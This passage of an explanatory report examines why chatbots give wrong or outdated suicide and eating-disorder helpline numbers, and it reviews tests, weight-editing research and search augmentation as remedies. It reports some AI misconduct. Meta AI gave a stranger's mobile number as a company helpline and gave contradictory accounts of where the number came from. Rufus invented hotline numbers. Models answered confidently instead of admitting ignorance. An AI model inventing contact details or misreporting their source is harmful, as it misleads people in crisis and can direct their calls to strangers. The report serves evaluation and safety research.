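Experts told Hart that the chatbots should have asked for his location before answering, instead of adding the question below a wrong number. Pooja Saini, a Liverpool John Moores University professor who specialises in suicide prevention, said that DeepSeek and Microsoft's Copilot produced a really useful list of local services when told to look in Liverpool. Asking first adds a step that the person may not take. A chatbot could reduce that risk by giving a likely number for the user's country and asking for confirmation in the same reply.

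The two European tests had different results on how much stating a location helps. It corrected the answers of the chatbots Hart asked about, but close to half of the Polish sample was still wrong. Hart tested later, and his sample contained more products from large AI companies. British helplines also probably appear far more often than Polish ones in the English text that dominates training data. Any of these differences could explain the results.

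The language of the prompt could also matter. Hart wrote in English, which gives a chatbot little reason to prefer Britain over the United States. A message in Polish or Japanese would narrow down the country even without location data, so results from English prompts may not apply to other languages. There is little evidence on this. In *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues (2026) reviewed 11 studies, including the RAND and Polish ones, and found that none included a cross-cultural evaluation. Their review accepted only studies available in English, so it may have missed tests in other languages.

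### Numbers that never existed

Futurism tested Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, at some point after its 2024 launch. Reporters posed as customers threatening suicide. One prompt asked for product recommendations for a suicide, and another used "unalive", a slang word people use online to get past filters. Rufus often declined and offered a hotline, but the numbers were frequently wrong. The two numbers that Futurism prints are different, and both have eleven digits.

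The combination of invented numbers and an outdated name fits how models learn. Rufus reproduced the general form of a crisis referral, with an area code and a promise of free 24-hour support, but not the correct digits. One of the two numbers has 273 right after the area code, as the real ten-digit Lifeline number does, though this could be chance.

Rufus gave the correct number, 988, in at least one conversation before Amazon intervened. The product therefore had access to the right number, and a tester who tried only that prompt would have reported no problem.

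Soon after Futurism contacted Amazon, many of the same prompts began to return what looked like a fixed message pointing to 988. A fixed message is a good way to prevent wrong digits because the model doesn't have to generate the number, but someone must keep it up to date, and it covers only the conversations that trigger it. Amazon also stopped Rufus from answering questions about ropes after talk of suicide, which Futurism had specifically flagged, but did not do the same for other dangerous products.

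An invented number of the correct length can do more harm than one that is too long, because it may belong to somebody. *To avoid admitting ignorance, Meta AI says man's number is a company helpline* (2025) describes a user named Smethurst asking Meta AI for help with a query about TransPennine Express, a British train company. Meta AI gave him a private individual's mobile number as the helpline. When pressed, it said that it had generated digits in the format of a UK mobile number and had not taken them from a database, but it contradicted itself repeatedly in the same conversation, so its explanation is unreliable. Whatever the source of the number, the same error with a crisis line would have sent calls from people in danger to a stranger.

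*AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time*, a larger check of customer service lines by the marketing agency Seer Interactive, put 178 prompts about named brands to seven AI models and compared the numbers they gave with those on each brand's own customer service page. The models gave a number for 91% of the prompts, and the agency says 64% matched. It reports that ChatGPT had the lowest accuracy, at 68%, and Gemini the highest, at 89%.

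The overall rate of 64% and the worst model's 68% can't have the same denominator, because an overall rate can't be lower than the worst model's. Perhaps the 64% is a share of all prompts, including the 9% for which the models gave no number. In that case, 27% of prompts produced a wrong number, and about 30% of the numbers given were wrong (27 out of 91). Either figure would be alarming for a crisis line, but neither applies directly to crisis lines. A company can have dozens of numbers for different departments and countries, so some of the mismatches may have reached the right company. A national suicide line also appears on far more web pages than a retailer's returns desk.

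The agency found that 59% of the sources the models cited were third-party sites such as GetHuman, where numbers can be out of date or open to tampering by scammers. At least some of the wrong numbers probably came from inaccurate pages the models had found. A model would repeat those numbers even if it read the pages perfectly and had no faulty memory.

### Scores that count a referral without checking it

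Many larger tests record whether a chatbot offered help but don't check whether the number it gave works, so a chatbot can score well by giving dead numbers. In *Are Large Language Models Clinically Safe in Mental Health Crises?*, Sentio, which trains psychotherapists, compared six models on crisis prompts. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT encouraged the user to seek professional help in every response. The models gave specific resources, such as a hotline number, much less often. DeepSeek scored highest on that measure, at 0.83, and Grok 3 never provided any.

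Chatbots can also give a number too late, which a count of referrals doesn't show. In *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, therapists read conversations between a simulated user and seven chatbots. Only three of the seven gave a specific number. Claude suggested 911 and a Character.AI chatbot suggested a suicide prevention hotline, both in the tenth message, two messages after the user had indicated suicidal thoughts. Both gave the number as plain text that the user would have to type into a phone. Gemini mentioned the US national line several times. The therapists counted the late referrals as missed opportunities, although the numbers themselves were not the problem.

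*Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2025) used a finer scale, from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate). The researchers collected three replies from each of five models to 2,046 messages from public mental health datasets, or about 30,700 replies in all. Another AI model gave each reply a single score, following a protocol designed by experts. The researchers chose this model as the judge because it agreed with human experts more than the other candidates did on a smaller set. Harmful replies were rare from gpt-5-nano and DeepSeek's model, and markedly more common from gpt-4o-mini, Llama 4 Scout and Grok 4 Fast. All five models relied heavily on stock replies and often failed to fit the user's situation.

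Giving a hotline for the wrong country is one way a reply can fail to fit the user's situation, but an average mark can't show how often this happened, because each mark covers the whole reply, including its tone and any dangerous advice. Some messages also don't show which hotline would be right. Someone who writes only "I wish I didn't exist anymore" hasn't named a country, so no single local number is correct. The best reply would ask where the person is or point to an international directory, and markers need a rule for comparing that with a reply that confidently gives 988, which would be right for Americans but useless in most other countries.

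An AI judge whose training ended before a helpline changed its number could also accept the old number and mark down the new one. Checking the judge's agreement with human experts on tone and safety would not reveal this error unless the experts had looked up each number. A judge that grades referral details needs a current list of them, with the country and the date of the last check.

The largest recent test measures how well chatbots recognise danger. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that Transluce, a San Francisco non-profit, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between chatbots and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Transluce measured dozens of models on 14 behaviours, using anonymised patterns from real chats, supplied by OpenAI and Anthropic, to make the simulated users more lifelike. Newer chatbots were better at identifying suicide risk. This makes accurate numbers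 more important, because a chatbot that notices more people in danger will presumably give more of them a number to call.

Rules have received less attention than phone numbers. The nearest evidence comes from the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, which compared chatbots' answers about UK public services with official government sources. The models included Claude 4.5 Haiku, Gemini 3 Flash and ChatGPT-4o, according to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*. Many answers were correct, but quality varied, particularly for specialised or less common queries. The models attempted every query, even when the result was incomplete or wrong, and rarely indicated that they lacked an answer. Questions about reporting duties and rules on medicines are also specialised, and comparing answers with an official source is the right way to test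 them.

### Single runs, replaced versions and hidden layers

Ayers's team asked each question once, and Hart's first results mostly rest on one request per chatbot. A wrong number in a single run proves that the error happens, but a correct one proves very little. Suppose a chatbot gives the correct number in *n* independent runs. The highest error rate *p* that would still produce such a clean record 5% of the time satisfies (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so

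*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

After one clean run, *p* is 95%. After ten it is 26%, and after RAND's 100 it is 3%. Getting it down to 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean runs. Hart's VPN checks add a few runs for ChatGPT and Gemini, but far too few to call either reliable. Even thousands of runs of one wording wouldn't be enough, because the results differed so much between "I am an alcoholic" and "I am drinking".

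Chatbot versions also change quickly. RAND ran its test in October 2024, and the results appeared in August 2025. Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) put the same 30 questions to chatbots in early 2026 for *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*. By then, newer models had replaced all three that RAND tested, so the old number in GPT-4o mini's answers does not show that ChatGPT still gives it.

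Some products changed because of the tests. Meta told Hart it had fixed a technical glitch, and when he sent his original request again, Meta AI guided him to local resources. The makers of Ash said he had probably seen an earlier version. Companies have a strong incentive to fix the exact failure a reporter shows them. A retest with the same prompt then overstates how well the product works, so a fair retest needs different wordings and different countries.

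The source of an error is the hardest thing to learn from these tests, because a number on the screen could come from the model's weights, the system prompt, a web search or a separate safety filter that adds a pop-up. Hart's retest of Ash happened to show two of these sources at once. The reply still gave the US line, while the pop-up beside it gave correct British resources. The company had apparently added a second answer without changing the first, leaving a distressed user to choose between them.

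Most of the other errors have several possible explanations. The old number in ChatGPT's voice mode could reflect an older model or different instructions. The US lines that Claude gave in London could come from its memory or from a standard crisis message. Each cause would need a different fix. Editing a model's weights, for example, would not correct a US number that a programmer had typed into an app, as in Earkick's default contacts.

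A tester with API access to the model could narrow this down by first sending the crisis message many times, with no system prompt and no search, and recording the numbers it gives. The tester would then add the user's country, then a page with the current number, and finally switch to the full consumer app, noting at which step the answer changed. If the old number appeared at the first step and persisted after the page was added, the fault would lie in how the model weighs its training data against the text it is given. If the old number appeared only in the app, the company would need to check its own instructions and filters.

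## Experiments on editing a model's weights

If a chatbot recommends a closed helpline because the old fact is in its weights, the most direct repair is to change the weights. Researchers test such edits by asking a model the same questions before and after. Only the weights change, so they can be fairly sure that the edit caused any difference in the answers. But most of these experiments use small open models and facts about celebrities, companies and places. None of the studies described here reports editing a phone number or a helpline, so applying their results to those facts is an inference.

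Suppose a developer's model still recommends the eating disorders helpline that NEDA closed in 2023. The developer wants the model to name the successor, the National Alliance for Eating Disorders helpline.

### Finding the layer that recalls a fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known editing method, Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each with an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward step, which processes each token separately. ROME treats part of the feed-forward step as a store that maps keys to values. A key *k* is a list of numbers that represents a subject, such as the NEDA helpline. A value *v* is a list of numbers that represents what the model has learned about that subject. A table of weights, *W*, turns the key into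 the value, so that *Wk* ≈ *v*.

The researchers used causal tracing to find which layers help the model recall a fact. This method runs the same sentence three times. In the first run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle", while the researchers record its internal activity. In the second, they add random noise to the tokens of "Space Needle", and the model usually gets the answer wrong. In the third, they keep the noise but restore one piece of the recorded activity. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that piece helped the model recall the fact.

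The ROME team traced 1,000 statements in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights. Adding noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the activity in layer 15 at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only the feed-forward steps at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. ROME therefore edits the feed-forward step of a middle layer, targeting the last token of the subject's name. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reported a mismatch between where tracing locates facts and where edits work, so a successful edit doesn't prove that the fact was stored in the edited layer.

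### Writing in the new fact

To edit the helpline fact, ROME first computes its key, *k*∗. It puts various random openings before the words "NEDA helpline", runs each version through the model, and averages the keys that reach the chosen layer. ROME then searches for a value, *v*∗, that makes the model complete "The NEDA helpline is now run by the" with "National Alliance for Eating Disorders". The search also penalises values that change how the model completes "NEDA helpline is a", so that the model still represents the subject as a helpline.

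The last step changes the weights:

*W*′ = *W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*∗)ᵀ, where Λ = (*v*∗ − *Wk*∗) / ((*C*⁻¹*k*∗)ᵀ*k*∗).

- *W* is the layer's original table of weights, and *W*′ is the edited one.
- *Wk*∗ is the value the layer returned for the helpline before the edit, so *v*∗ − *Wk*∗ is the correction needed.
- *C* describes the keys the layer usually receives. It equals *KK*ᵀ, where each column of *K* is a key, and the researchers estimated it from Wikipedia text. *C*⁻¹ is its inverse.
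- The raised T turns a column of numbers into a row, or swaps a table's rows and columns.
- Λ is the correction divided by a single number, which gives it the right size.

Multiplying the new weights by the helpline's key gives *W*′*k*∗ = *Wk*∗ + (*v*∗ − *Wk*∗) = *v*∗, so the layer now returns exactly the value that ROME chose. For any other key *k*, the returned value shifts by

(*v*∗ − *Wk*∗) × ((*C*⁻¹*k*∗)ᵀ*k*) / ((*C*⁻¹*k*∗)ᵀ*k*∗).

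The fraction measures how much the two keys overlap. If it is 0, the other fact's value stays the same, and if it is 0.1, the value shifts by a tenth of the correction. Two eating disorder helplines probably have more similar keys than a helpline and a football club, so an edit to one helpline is more likely to change what the model stores about the other.

### Editing many facts at once

ROME edits one fact at a time. The same group's next method, MEMIT, can write in thousands together. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*. For each layer it edits, MEMIT computes the change

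Δ = *RK*₁ᵀ(*C*₀ + *K*₁*K*₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

Here *K*₁ contains the keys of all the new facts, *R* is the gap between the values the layer returns for them and the values it should return, and *C*₀ represents what the layer already stores. A larger *C*₀ makes the change smaller, which protects old facts but makes the new ones fit less closely. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers (six in GPT-J, a model with six billion weights).

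"Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer" (Meng et al., 2022) describes a method called MEMIT, which the researchers used to write 10,000 facts into the language model GPT-J. Afterwards the model gave the new answer to 96.7% of the edited questions and to 89.7% of reworded ones. When they instead used ROME, an earlier method that edits one fact at a time, and applied it 10,000 times in a row, the figures were 21.0% and 19.6%.

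### How researchers score an edit

Most studies report three scores. Reliability, also called efficacy, measures whether the edit works when someone asks about the edited fact directly. Generalisation measures whether it still works when the question is reworded. Locality, also called specificity, measures whether the edit leaves other facts unchanged. On GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 100% for reliability and 96.4% for generalisation, while its locality score was 75.4%, compared with 78.1% before any edit. Ordinary fine-tuning, which trains the model further on the new fact, also scored 100% for reliability, but its locality score was only 40.4%.

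Studies differ in how strictly they define success. Under the ROME scores, an edit succeeds if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) requires the model to produce the new answer. Only the stricter definition makes sense for a phone number, because the new number could become more probable than the old one while the model still outputs a third number.

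Locality scores can mislead too. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) tested an unedited Llama 3 model with eight billion weights on 2,000 questions that ZsRE, a widely used dataset, provides for this score. The model's knowledge matched the dataset's answers on only about 33% of them. Questions about facts a model already has wrong can't show whether an edit damaged its correct knowledge.

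### When the user does not name the helpline

Someone in distress might write that they can't stop making themselves sick after meals, and ask whom to call. That message doesn't contain the name of the NEDA helpline, whose key the developer edited. People in distress are unlikely to ask who runs the helpline.

ROME's edits also work in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that a model stores "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" separately from "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle", so changing both takes two edits. By the same reasoning, an edit that links NEDA's helpline to its successor would not change the model's link from eating disorders to NEDA. The model could then name the successor when asked about NEDA but still recommend the closed helpline to someone who only describes symptoms.

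An edit can also fail because of how a prompt is worded, even when the user names the subject. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, edited facts phrased as questions and then gave the model the same facts as unfinished sentences. The model failed to produce the new answer about 70% of the time. In one case, they had changed Martha Neumark's year of birth to 1904, but the model completed "Martha Neumark was born on" with a date in 1869.

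An edit should also change the facts that follow from it. If an edit records that NEDA's helpline has closed, for example, the model should also stop telling people to use the helpline's online chat. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) call these consequences ripple effects in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. They built a test from 2,000 recent facts, 1,000 random ones and 1,000 about popular subjects, and used it on three editing methods, including ROME and MEMIT. They scored only edits that had worked, and asked only follow-up questions the model could answer before the edit.

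Average accuracy across the models was still only 38 to 66%. Edits carried over well to other names for the same subject, with at least 86.8% accuracy in every setting, so an edit to "the NEDA helpline" would probably also apply to "the National Eating Disorders Association helpline". Accuracy was much lower on facts that required a logical step. For GPT-J edited with ROME, it was 53.8% for random subjects and 5.5% for popular ones. Edits also disturbed other facts about the same subject. In GPT-2, the three methods averaged only 34 to 39% accuracy on facts that should have stayed the same, so an edit to who runs a helpline might change what the model says about its opening hours.

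ROME's accuracy rose with model size in this study, which is some reason to expect better results on today's much larger models. But the largest model edited in the study had 20 billion weights.

*MQuAKE*, a benchmark by Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023), tests edited models on questions that combine several facts. If an edit changes the British prime minister from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak, the model should also give a new answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" Before editing, GPT-J answered 40.5% of such questions correctly. After MEMIT edits, it recalled 96.2% of the new facts but answered only 7.0% of the combined questions correctly. The scoring was generous, because a correct answer to any one of a question's three wordings counted.

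Those edits were deliberately false, which might have made them harder to absorb, so the researchers repeated the test with 1,868 questions about real changes between 2021 and 2023, such as new heads of government. ROME and MEMIT inserted every new fact, yet accuracy on the combined questions fell from 34.3% to 0.3%. Prompting the model to reason step by step raised accuracy to 11.3% with ROME and 4.8% with MEMIT. Current chatbots often reason before they answer, so they may make better use of an edit than GPT-J did.

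A request from someone who only describes symptoms resembles these combined questions, because the model has to connect the symptoms to an eating disorder, the disorder to a helpline, and the helpline to its successor. *ChainEdit* (2025) tries to address this by using logical rules to work out which other facts an edit should change. For a helpline, someone would still have to decide which descriptions of distress should lead to it.

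### Other languages and other countries

When a helpline in the United States is replaced, Spanish and English speakers should both be given the new one, but edits often fail to carry over between languages. *Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2023) edited several multilingual models in English and tested them in Chinese, then did the reverse. The models had difficulty using an edit in the other language, and an edit could also change unrelated answers in that language.

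*On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) distinguishes two reasons an edit made in one language may fail in another. The edit may barely change how the model represents the fact in the second language, or it may change that representation in a different direction from the one an edit made in that language would need. Making the model's representations of different languages more alike helped edits spread between languages, but did not consistently make them succeed, and it could affect the model's other abilities.

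English and Spanish share an alphabet, many word roots and the digits used in phone numbers, and a Spanish speaker may well write NEDA's name in English. Edits may therefore carry over better between these two languages than between English and Chinese. A developer would still need to test the edit in every language the product supports, and perhaps make a separate edit for each.

Even after a perfect edit, the model gives a user in Ireland the wrong answer, because the replacement helpline is American. The weights don't contain the user's location, so an edit can't correct an answer meant for another country unless the conversation or some other source supplies the user's country.

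MEMIT also accepts only one answer for each combination of subject and relation, so "the suicide crisis line" can't have both 988 and 116 123 as its number. A developer would have to edit "the suicide crisis line in the United States" and "the suicide crisis line in Ireland" as separate subjects. If someone then asks for "a crisis line" without naming a country, nobody knows which number, if either, the edited model would give.

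### Damage that builds up over many edits

Helplines keep changing, so a developer would have to keep editing the model. Gupta and colleagues tested the effect of repeated editing on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. With ROME, nearly every new edit worked at first, but the model slowly forgot earlier edits and got worse at ordinary language tasks. Then, between 100 and 1,000 edits, it suddenly lost almost all the edited facts and could no longer do the tasks. With MEMIT, this collapse came after about 1,400 edits.

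The researchers found that each edit moves the changed layer a little further from its original state, until the rest of the model can no longer use its output. Some single ROME edits moved the layer about 400 times as far as a normal edit and disabled the model even when they were the first edit made. No single MEMIT edit did this, probably because MEMIT spreads each change over several layers. *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (2024) reports a much lower limit for Llama 2. Most methods preserved that model's general abilities for fewer than 20 edits, although a few did so for hundreds.

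If 5% of a list of 1,600 helplines changed each year, as in the earlier example, a developer would need about 80 edits a year to keep the list current, and could reach the lower end of ROME's range in the second year. Adding all 1,600 numbers one at a time would exceed the number of edits at which MEMIT collapsed in this study, although MEMIT handled 10,000 facts in a single batch.

Facts about some helplines would also need repeated edits. When 988's LGBTQ+ option closed and later reopened, a developer would have had to edit the model and then reverse the edit. Gupta and colleagues never edited the same subject twice, so their results don't show how well a reversal works.

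### When the model has to write the whole answer

Until recently, many editing studies tested models with teacher forcing, in which the model predicts each token of the answer after seeing the correct earlier tokens, even if it would have got those wrong itself. The test also stops at the length of the correct answer, so it doesn't show anything the model would have added afterwards.

Scoring an edit by counting matching tokens can make it look much better than it is when the answer is a phone number. Suppose the model predicts each token correctly 96% of the time when the earlier ones are right. The score would be 96%, but the model would write a five-token number entirely correctly only 0.96⁵, or about 82%, of the time. For a ten-token number, the figure is about 66%.

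Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured the gap in *The Mirage of Model Editing*. They built a set of 19,249 questions from three existing question-answering datasets and edited models to correct the models' wrong answers. The models then wrote complete answers without help, and another AI model judged whether these were correct. Across six editing methods, Llama 2 answered only 38.5% of the edited questions correctly, compared with about 96% in earlier kinds of test. The table shows the results for Llama 3 with eight billion weights. The last two columns come from a separate run in which the researchers made 1,000 edits in a row.

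| Method | Older test, one edit | Realistic test, one edit | Realistic test, 1,000 edits | Unrelated answers kept after 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M (fine-tuning) | 100% | 56.0% | 22.9% | 0.4% |
| ROME (corrected version) | 98.7% | 69.1% | 0.1% | 0% |
| MEMIT | 96.7% | 64.9% | 0% | 0% |
| GRACE (extra memory) | 99.9% | 1.8% | 2.2% | 100% |
| WISE (extra memory) | 91.0% | 12.1% | 7.2% | 10.4% |

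GRACE and WISE store edits in added components without changing the original weights. GRACE left the model's other knowledge intact, but its edits hardly ever worked.

Many failures came after the correct answer, when edited models repeated themselves or added false statements. One model, asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, answered "April 1st" and continued "ends at noon on April 2nd". An edited model might therefore give the right helpline number and then add the old one. A test that cuts off the output at the length of the correct answer would miss this mistake.

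*Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (Thede, Roth and colleagues, 2025) tested editing methods on real-world changes. The researchers compared successive copies of Wikidata, a public database of facts, from February to July 2024 and turned the differences into 506,035 questions and answers. They tested five models with roughly seven to eight billion weights. ROME and MEMIT broke down within the first few hundred updates. WISE lasted longer, but within 10,000 updates its accuracy had fallen back to its level before any editing. Retrieval, included for comparison, did far better than any editing method.

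These updates resemble helpline changes more than deliberately false facts do, but the researchers removed every case in which one subject and relation had several answers. Many referral facts have several answers, because a charity can have separate numbers for calls and texts, or for different regions.

### AlphaEdit and other newer methods

*AlphaEdit* (2024) was designed to prevent this kind of damage. It takes a sample of facts the model should keep and restricts each edit to changes that don't affect their keys. If *K*₀ contains those keys, AlphaEdit computes a table *P* for which *PK*₀ = 0 and multiplies the change Δ by it. Then

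(*W* + Δ*P*)*K*₀ = *WK*₀,

so the layer returns the same values for the sampled facts after the edit as before. Facts outside the sample have no such guarantee.

In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) repeated the original tests and largely confirmed the results. After 2,000 edits to Llama 3, the new answer was more probable than the old one in 99% of cases, and in 93% when they reworded the prompt. But the share of correct answers on closely related facts fell from 89% to 69%. If editing helpline details had the same effect, correcting some of them could make the model wrong about others that had been right.

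The two researchers then tested up to 10,000 edits. Performance was stable up to 3,000 but declined after about 5,000. AlphaEdit's advantage also varied across newer model families, which arrange their layers differently. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that AlphaEdit did not work at all with Llama 2 and Mistral. Suresh and Hariharan also found that many edits weakened the models' safety-related refusals. A developer who edits many helplines would therefore have to recheck how the model responds to dangerous requests, which may come from the same people who need a helpline.

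Several other methods are designed to handle more edits. *Massive Editing for Large Language Models Based on Dynamic Weight Generation* (2025) reports that its method's performance declined more slowly than that of rival methods as the number of edits grew from 1,024 to 10,000. Researchers have also begun to use more realistic tests. Both *EtCon* (2025) and *CrispEdit* (2026) follow Yang's approach of judging the answers the model writes. *CrispEdit* does this after 3,000 edits.

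These studies have used small models. CrispEdit's main tests used a version of Llama 3 with eight billion weights. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) used GPT-2 XL and a Llama 2 model with seven billion weights, and tested only 120 edits because of the computation required. The largest model edited in any of these studies is GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion weights and dates from 2022. Companies may have edited larger models privately, but these experiments can't show how well editing works at that size.

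### Small, targeted fine-tuning

A developer can also fine-tune the model on a short list of corrected facts, which is a lighter version of the retraining described earlier. One common form, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Thede and colleagues trained such added weights on each batch of Wikidata changes. For about the first 100,000 updates, the model learned new facts well and outperformed models updated with the specialised editing methods. Its accuracy then declined, eventually to or below its level before any updates.

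Averaging the additions from successive rounds, a technique called model merging, mostly prevented this decline. Merging did slightly worse than plain LoRA at first but better after about 100,000 updates. Training on new facts sometimes improved recall of earlier ones. A list of helplines would need far fewer updates than that, so plain LoRA might be enough.

The other studies are less encouraging about fine-tuning. In Gupta and colleagues' experiments, a model fine-tuned on one fact after another soon lost all but a handful of them. Yang and colleagues found that after 1,000 changes, fine-tuning kept an average of 40.5% of its edits across three models, more than any other method, but it destroyed most of the models' unrelated knowledge.

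It isn't clear why the results differ so much. Thede's team trained on tens of thousands of facts at a time, which may have kept the model from overfitting to any one of them. But in Yang's tests, fine-tuning worked best with one fact at a time and got much worse with larger batches. A developer would have to test the exact procedure on the exact model, and include questions unrelated to helplines.

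### Would the results hold for helplines?

Phone numbers may be harder to edit than the names used in most of these experiments, because a model has fewer associations with them. Meng and colleagues did not investigate numerical knowledge in their work on ROME. They warn against using language models as an authoritative source of facts in critical settings, partly because a model will still produce plausible guesses after a successful edit.

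Short, famous numbers could be easier to edit. Most current models have probably seen 988 many times, so an edit would only need to strengthen a link that already exists. A county helpline's new number may not be in the weights, and the edit would then have to add every digit.

These methods suit phone numbers better than rules. ROME and MEMIT store a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "NEDA helpline", "run by" and "National Alliance", but a duty to report suspected abuse has several conditions. A developer could add a separate fact for every combination of conditions, but the model would still have to combine the right facts when a user describes a situation. Edited models did worst at combining facts in Zhong's tests.

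### Who can make an edit

Zhong and colleagues point out that weight-editing methods need direct access to the model's internals and take a lot of computing power on large models. OpenAI, Anthropic or Google could edit their own models, but a university that uses one of those models through an API could not, and neither could the National Alliance, which would be the first to know if its number changed.

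Anyone can edit an open-weight model such as Llama, but an edit changes only the copy it is made on. If Meta corrected a helpline number in a new release, a counselling app running last year's download would keep giving the old number until its operator installed the new version or repeated the edit. The table *C* and the keys also differ between models, so a developer who maintains five models has to compute and test the same correction five times.

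## Evidence on looking facts up when asked

An operator that can't edit a model's weights can still give the model a search tool. When a helpline changes its number, the model can then find the new one as soon as it appears on a web page. But a lookup has several steps, and a failure at any of them can produce a wrong number. Suppose someone in Ireland tells a chatbot that they can't stop making themselves sick after meals, and asks whom to call. The chatbot has to:

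- decide to search instead of answering from memory
- word the search so that it asks for Irish services
- find a page that is up to date
- choose the right page if several disagree
- copy the number exactly

Researchers have mostly tested these steps with questions about news, sport and public figures, so the results are only a rough guide to how well helpline lookups would work.

Search greatly improved GPT-4's answers in an early experiment. For *FreshLLMs*, Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023) wrote 600 questions, including some with answers that change within a year and some that rest on a false premise. On 26 April 2023 they put 500 of them to GPT-4 and other models, and counted an answer as correct only if everything in it was true and current. GPT-4 alone scored 28.6%. Its score rose to 75.6% when the researchers searched Google for each question and put ten results into the prompt, and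 to 61.4% with only one result. On the fastest-changing facts, ten results raised the score from 12.0% to 59.2%.

The researchers ran a search for every question, so GPT-4 did not choose whether to search or which search terms to use. Current chatbots usually make both choices.

### Deciding to search

Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, measured when five commercial models chose to search. Their test had 200 questions about details in news articles from 17 and 18 November 2025, which the models had probably not seen in training, and 200 about general knowledge. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched for at least 90% of the news questions and only 1% of the general ones. With search, both answered 83% of the news questions correctly, up from 37% and 24% without it. Mistral Small searched for only 39 of 191 news questions. It got 38 of those 39 right,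 but for 90 of the others it replied, without searching, that it lacked the information.

The wording of a question affected whether the models searched. About 58% of the news questions contained a year or a word such as "recent". The researchers scored each model from −1 to 1. Models gained points for searching and then answering correctly, and usually lost points for not searching. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast scored 0.83 to 0.85 on questions with such a time cue and 0.57 to 0.58 on the rest. "Can you give me a crisis hotline number?" has no time cue and sounds like a general knowledge question, so a model may well answer it from memory. The models tested were small and answered each question only once, and newer ones may search more readily.

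Someone in distress is also unlikely to ask whether a helpline still exists. *BlindToChange* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) tested whether models check for changes without being asked, using recent deaths and departures from office. Each question had a direct and an indirect version. One direct question was whether Tony Hoare, a British computer scientist who died in March 2026, was alive. The indirect version was a request for veteran British computer scientists who could write a foreword for a book, and a correct answer had to leave him out.

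The researchers tested six models with their companies' own search tools. On questions about deaths, the median drop in accuracy from direct to indirect questions was 40.5 percentage points when the models did little reasoning and 27.5 points when they did a lot. On questions about departures from office, the median drops were 18.7 and 15.0 points.

In a separate run, eight models had the same search tool. With little reasoning, Claude Opus 4.7 correctly answered 96.5% of the direct questions about deaths but only 26.5% of the indirect ones. It ran no search for 68% of the indirect questions, and got 79% right when it searched at least twice. With more reasoning, GPT-5.4's accuracy on indirect questions about deaths rose from 35.5% to 94.5%. Across the models, nearly all of the improvement came from searching for the change more often.

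Phukan and colleagues suggest that models check officeholders more readily because offices change hands routinely. A helpline's closure is probably more like a death, because it is rare and nothing in the user's message hints at it. The test kept only the indirect questions for which a model without search had named the person in all three attempts. The accuracy figures therefore measure how often search corrects a wrong answer the model consistently gives from memory. This is narrower than how often a model's recommendations are wrong.

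An operator can avoid the problem by having its software run a search whenever a message suggests a crisis. But *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) reports that noisy or irrelevant results can make a model less likely to answer "I don't know." Someone who asks for a local service that doesn't exist might then get the number of a different service.

### Wording the search and finding a current page

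Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, put 144 questions about fast-changing facts to 13 models and traced the wrong answers of the two best, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to particular steps. For each failure, they checked whether the search had found the information needed and, if not, whether the query was at fault. They then gave the model the right pages and had it answer again.

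Bad queries or missing pages played a part in 27.8% of GPT-5.4's failures and 23.1% of Gemini's. More often, the model had the right pages and still went wrong, as happened in 88.9% of GPT-5.4's failures and all of Gemini's. Some failures involved both problems.

This count doesn't distinguish queries that omit the country from queries with other faults. Hart's test gives some reason for concern about omitted countries, because Claude and Meta AI offered him US resources even though both could tell him where he was. A model that doesn't use the user's location in its answer could also leave it out of its search. A search for just "eating disorder helpline" would probably return mostly American pages.

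The choice of search tool also made a large difference. GPT-5.4 answered 70.1% of the questions correctly with OpenAI's own search and 48.6% with no search. With two outside search tools, Tavily and DuckDuckGo, it scored 41.0% and 36.1%, worse than with no search at all. Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller open model, improved with every tool. An operator that connects a model to a different search engine therefore can't assume it will perform as it does in the company's own app.

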